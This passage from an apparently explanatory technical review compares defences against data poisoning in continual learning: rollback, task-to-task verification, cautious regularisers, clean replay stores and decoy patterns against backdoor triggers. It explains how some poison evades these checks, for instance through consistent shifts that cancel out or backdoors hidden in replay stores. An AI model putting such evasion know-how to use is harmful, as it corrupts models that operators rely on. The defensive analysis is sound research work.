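Restoring the old model recovers its exact accuracy on earlier tasks but loses the new classes. Pawlak and colleagues didn't measure accuracy after a rollback, but their other results allow a rough estimate if we assume the model scores zero on the skipped task and matches a clean run on the others. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over all tasks, for models trained with the learning without forgetting method.

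| Data and blurred classes | No poison | Poison kept | Task skipped (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one of two | 60.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 60.5 | 57.8 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-100, half of ten | 48.8 | 39.9 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-100, all ten | 48.8 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

By this measure, skipping the task clearly helps in only one case out of four, because the model still learns a lot from blurred images. The estimates are probably a little low, since a model with fewer classes to learn forgets less and has fewer classes to confuse.

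The average also doesn't show how much accuracy drops on old concepts. With all ten classes blurred on CIFAR-100, average accuracy on the three earlier tasks ended at about 17%, compared with 31% in the clean run. An operator who cares mostly about the old tasks should roll back, but one who badly needs the new classes might not.

After an alarm, the operator can also look at the data before deciding what to do. Anyone who opened the files would see the blur, and the operator could ask for a clean copy and train again, so the rollback would only delay the new learning.

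### Comparing two updates in a row

If an earlier attack went unnoticed, the size of an update is a poor guide to whether the new data is poisoned. Hu and Duan point out that a large change can mean either that poisoned data is corrupting a good model or that clean data is correcting a damaged one.

Suppose a model estimates a single number whose true value is 5. Each task supplies a measurement, and the model moves its estimate halfway towards that measurement. One poisoned task supplies a measurement of 9.

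| Measurement | Model afterwards | Size of update | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 (poisoned) | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An operator who sees the model move from 7 to 6 can't tell whether 7 was wrong and the new data is correcting it, or 7 was right and the new data is poisoned. The clean updates also stay larger than usual for a while, so a threshold on size could block the data that would repair the model.

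The last column is a simple version of Hu and Duan's remedy, which they call task-to-task verification. If $w_t$ is the model after task $t$ and $c$ is the weight it gives to its old value, the score is

$$d_t=\frac{\left|(w_t-w_{t-1})-c\,(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})\right|}{1-c}$$

This equals the difference between the last two measurements. Anything that happened before those two tasks cancels out, so the score returns to zero while the model is still recovering. For a model with many parameters, matrices replace $c$ and describe the curvature of the loss, or how firmly each task's data determines each combination of parameters. For neural networks, the cancellation is only approximate.

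A high score means that two successive tasks disagree, but it doesn't identify which one is poisoned. The published algorithm therefore discards both and returns to the model from two updates ago, so it loses a clean task whenever it removes an isolated poisoned one.

The score can also miss poisoned tasks. If an attacker shifts several tasks in a row by the same amount, the shifts cancel, and the score is high only at the start and end of the run. An operator who gets an alarm should therefore also suspect the next few deliveries.

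### How much can slip past the check?

Hu and Duan prove a limit on the damage from $K$ poisoned tasks in a sequence of $T$. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single number. With the regulariser they use, the model ends up close to the plain average of all $T$ measurements. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the ordinary noise in each measurement and $\varepsilon$ the chance of a false alarm that the operator will accept over the whole sequence. The threshold is then

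$$\theta=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2T}{\varepsilon}}$$

A poisoned measurement that passes the check can be wrong by roughly $\theta$, but it has a weight of only $1/T$ in the average. If all $K$ errors point the same way, the squared error they cause is about

$$\left(\frac{K\theta}{T}\right)^2=\frac{2\sigma^2K^2}{\varepsilon T}$$

If the number of poisoned tasks $K$ is fixed, the damage shrinks as the total number of tasks $T$ grows, though slowly if $K$ is large. With ten poisoned tasks, $K^2/T$ is 1 after 100 tasks and 0.1 after 1,000. If the attacker keeps poisoning a tenth of all tasks, $K^2/T$ grows and the limit on the damage becomes useless.

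The threshold is very loose because it has to work for noise of any shape. With 100 tasks, $\sigma=1$ and a 5% chance of a false alarm, it is about 63, while a typical clean score is about 1.4. If the operator knows that the noise is Gaussian, a threshold of about 5 is enough.

The proof covers linear models, with poison only in the labels and the same true parameters in every task. Clean data about the concept therefore keeps arriving and outweighs the poison. In late poisoning, the later tasks contain no clean examples of the old concept, so the limit doesn't apply.

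### The test with ten poisoned tasks

Hu and Duan randomly divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks of 500 images each and poisoned ten of the tasks. They flagged any score above 2.5 times the average of the previous five. This caught all ten attacks on both datasets, although the attacks on CIFAR-100 were not visible in test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the defence stayed close to that of a run without attacks.

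However, the CIFAR-100 attack was crude. It added 10 to all 768 features of every image in a poisoned task. A filter that compared those images only with each other would have missed the shift, but an operator who compared their average features with those of earlier tasks would have seen it at once. The test doesn't show how the score would respond to a few flipped labels.

The random division also limited what the model lost in a rollback. Each task contained nearly all the classes, so the model could learn from the other tasks whatever it missed in a discarded one. If each task brought new classes, discarding two would leave the model untrained on both sets. Clean tasks would also differ more from each other, which could cause false alarms. The notes on the experiments describe going back only to the model before the current task, so the tests may not have included the full loss from discarding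 two updates.

### Learning less from noisy updates

Rollback doesn't help if nearly every task is poisoned, because the operator would have to discard nearly everything. For this case, Hu and Duan propose a regulariser that makes the model learn more cautiously. It handles bounded noise that averages to zero but not consistent shifts.

In the case of a single number, let the model's current squared error average $R$. It moves a share $g$ of the way towards the new measurement, and the attacker can add noise with variance $M$. The average squared error after the update is

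$$(1-g)^2R+g^2(\sigma^2+M)$$

When $R=1$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the best choice without an attack is $g=1/2$, which lowers the error to 0.5. If the attacker adds noise with variance 10, the same choice raises the error to 3. Reducing $g$ to $1/12$ gives an error of about 0.92 instead, so the model still improves a little. But if the attack never comes, this smaller $g$ lowers the error only to about 0.85 instead of 0.5.

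With many parameters, the attacker would put all the noise where the model is most sensitive to it. The regulariser reduces sensitivity there until the attacker gains nothing by choosing one exposed direction over another. In the special case Hu and Duan analyse, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ both with their regulariser and with one equivalent to EWC, so theirs improves only the constant factor.

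On CIFAR-100, with every task open to attack, the defence kept accuracy higher than EWC did. It would help little against label flips that always turn 0s into 1s, because their effect doesn't average to zero.

### Clean examples from old tasks

Unlike these checks, a store of clean old examples counteracts late poisoning by supplying the clean data whose absence the attack relies on. In the CIFAR-10 test by Pawlak and colleagues, such a store kept blur from harming the other tasks, and it also protected later tasks on CIFAR-100.

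The store didn't protect the poisoned task itself. With both of its classes blurred, accuracy on clean images from that CIFAR-10 task fell from 74.8% to zero. Without a store, Learning without Forgetting had lost only about ten points. Because the stored images were sharp, the network could rely on blur to tell the new classes from the old ones, as in joint training. Storing old examples protects old concepts, but in this test it made the damage to the new one worse.

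A store of clean images should resist flipped labels better when it has more weight in training. Suppose a model that knows the digits 0 to 7 trains on 10,000 new images, 100 of which are 0s with wrong labels. The operator has stored 50 clean images of each old digit. If every image counts equally, the balance formula gives the correct label a probability of 50/150, or 0.33, and the model gets 0s wrong. If the operator instead draws half of each training batch from the store, clean 0s make up 6.25% of a batch on average and flipped 0s make up 0.5%, which raises the probability to 0.93.

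That may be optimistic, because a network trained repeatedly on the same 50 images can memorise them and still misclassify other 0s. Neither Pawlak and colleagues nor Hu and Duan tested a store of real images as a defence against flipped labels from an old task.

### When replay helps and when it fails

Hu and Duan compared EWC with iCaRL, which stored 5 images per class on CIFAR-100 and 10 on CIFAR-10. With ten poisoned tasks out of 100, iCaRL did better. They explain that the attack affects only the current task, while the clean stored examples stop the model from drifting all the way in the attacker's direction.

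When any task could contain noise, iCaRL did significantly worse than EWC. Hu and Duan attribute this to iCaRL's lack of a regulariser, which leaves the model more sensitive to noise aimed at its weak points. Another reason may be that they refresh iCaRL's store of examples after each task, so under constant attack it would fill up with poisoned ones. They didn't test iCaRL with an EWC penalty, which would be the natural choice for an operator who doesn't know how often attacks will come.

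A poisoned store can be worse than no store at all. Ariffin and colleagues showed that flipping every stored label destroys an intrusion detector's accuracy, while a backdoor in the store leaves it almost intact. The backdoor's effect was clearer in the average F1 across classes, which gives every class equal weight. With the largest store, overall accuracy fell only from 0.9995 to 0.978, but average F1 fell from 0.996 to 0.893. With the smallest store, average F1 fell only to 0.968, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

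Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the store from tampering and rechecking its labels regularly. A checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, would reveal later tampering, but it wouldn't help if the examples were already poisoned when the operator saved them.

Generated examples are no substitute for a trusted store, since Kang and colleagues turned the generator itself into a source of wrong labels.

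### Choosing what to store

*Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for handling wrong labels during both training and storage. The model learns from replayed images by self-supervised learning, which doesn't use labels, so wrong ones can't affect it at that stage. A filter then chooses which examples to keep in the store by linking similar ones in randomly varied graphs and favouring those near the centre. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of web images with naturally occurring errors, the method kept very few wrongly labelled examples in the store and performed much better than combinations of existing methods.

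Filtering a store is easier than filtering an update. An operator who needs 50 examples from a delivery of 5,000 can reject everything that looks at all doubtful and still have plenty left, whereas a filter that strict would remove too much data from an ordinary update. But a store of only typical examples may not protect the model's accuracy on rare ones.

Kim and colleagues designed their method for mistakes, not attacks. Random errors are scattered, but an attacker can supply a group of similar samples that each look central because the others are close by. Clean-label poison has correct labels and may also look typical. If the store is small, people could check every image by hand, but they would miss alterations too faint to see.

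### Overpowering a hidden trigger

*Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (Umer, 2023) defends against backdoors without trying to find the poisoned samples. The operator trains the model to respond to a random, clearly visible pattern, which is meant to override the attacker's trigger. The trigger is weaker because the attacker has to keep it faint so that people won't see it. If this works, the model correctly classifies even images that contain the trigger. Presumably the operator also has to add the pattern to images when the model is in use.

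A journal article with the same title, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024), reports considerably better robustness for replay methods, using both stored and generated examples, on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The operator doesn't need to know which task or class the attacker has targeted or what the trigger looks like.

The defence works only if the trigger is weaker than the decoy. An attacker could use a more visible trigger, but someone might notice it. Ordinary label flips and the clean-label poison from the *PACOL* experiments don't use a trigger, so a decoy has nothing to override.

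### Storage, computation and lost learning

The table compares memory requirements for a network with half a million parameters, about the size of the rotated-digit network in the *PACOL* experiments. The figures are based on four bytes per number and a store of 2,000 small colour photographs.

| Defence | Extra storage | Extra computation | New learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation check and rollback | 2 MB | Repeated training on one early task, then a check after each update | Every flagged task |
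| Task-to-task verification | 3 TB, or 10 MB with an approximation | Curvature estimates for each task | Up to two tasks per alarm |
| Cautious regulariser | Curvature and error estimates | An optimisation problem for each task | Some of every task |
| Clean stored examples | 6 MB | Training on the store at every update | Little, unless the new task is poisoned |

The 3 TB comes from storing a number for every pair of parameters. Hu and Duan avoided this in their tests by using an approximation that stores only one number per parameter.

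Small stored photographs take up very little space, so the main obstacles to keeping them are privacy rules and the work of checking them. Where an operator is allowed to keep them, they are the protection for old concepts that needs the fewest resources. The operator can also use some of them to test whether to roll back the model, if those are set aside and never used for training.

The longer damage takes to show, the more saved models an operator needs. The attack by Kang and colleagues does its harm one task after the poison arrives, so the latest saved model would already have trained on the poison. A backdoor can stay unnoticed for much longer. If the operator discovers the poison after five more updates, they have to go back six updates and lose five clean tasks, unless they have kept that data and can train on it again. Ten saved copies of this small network would take up only 20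 MB, but ten copies of a large language model would be expensive to store.
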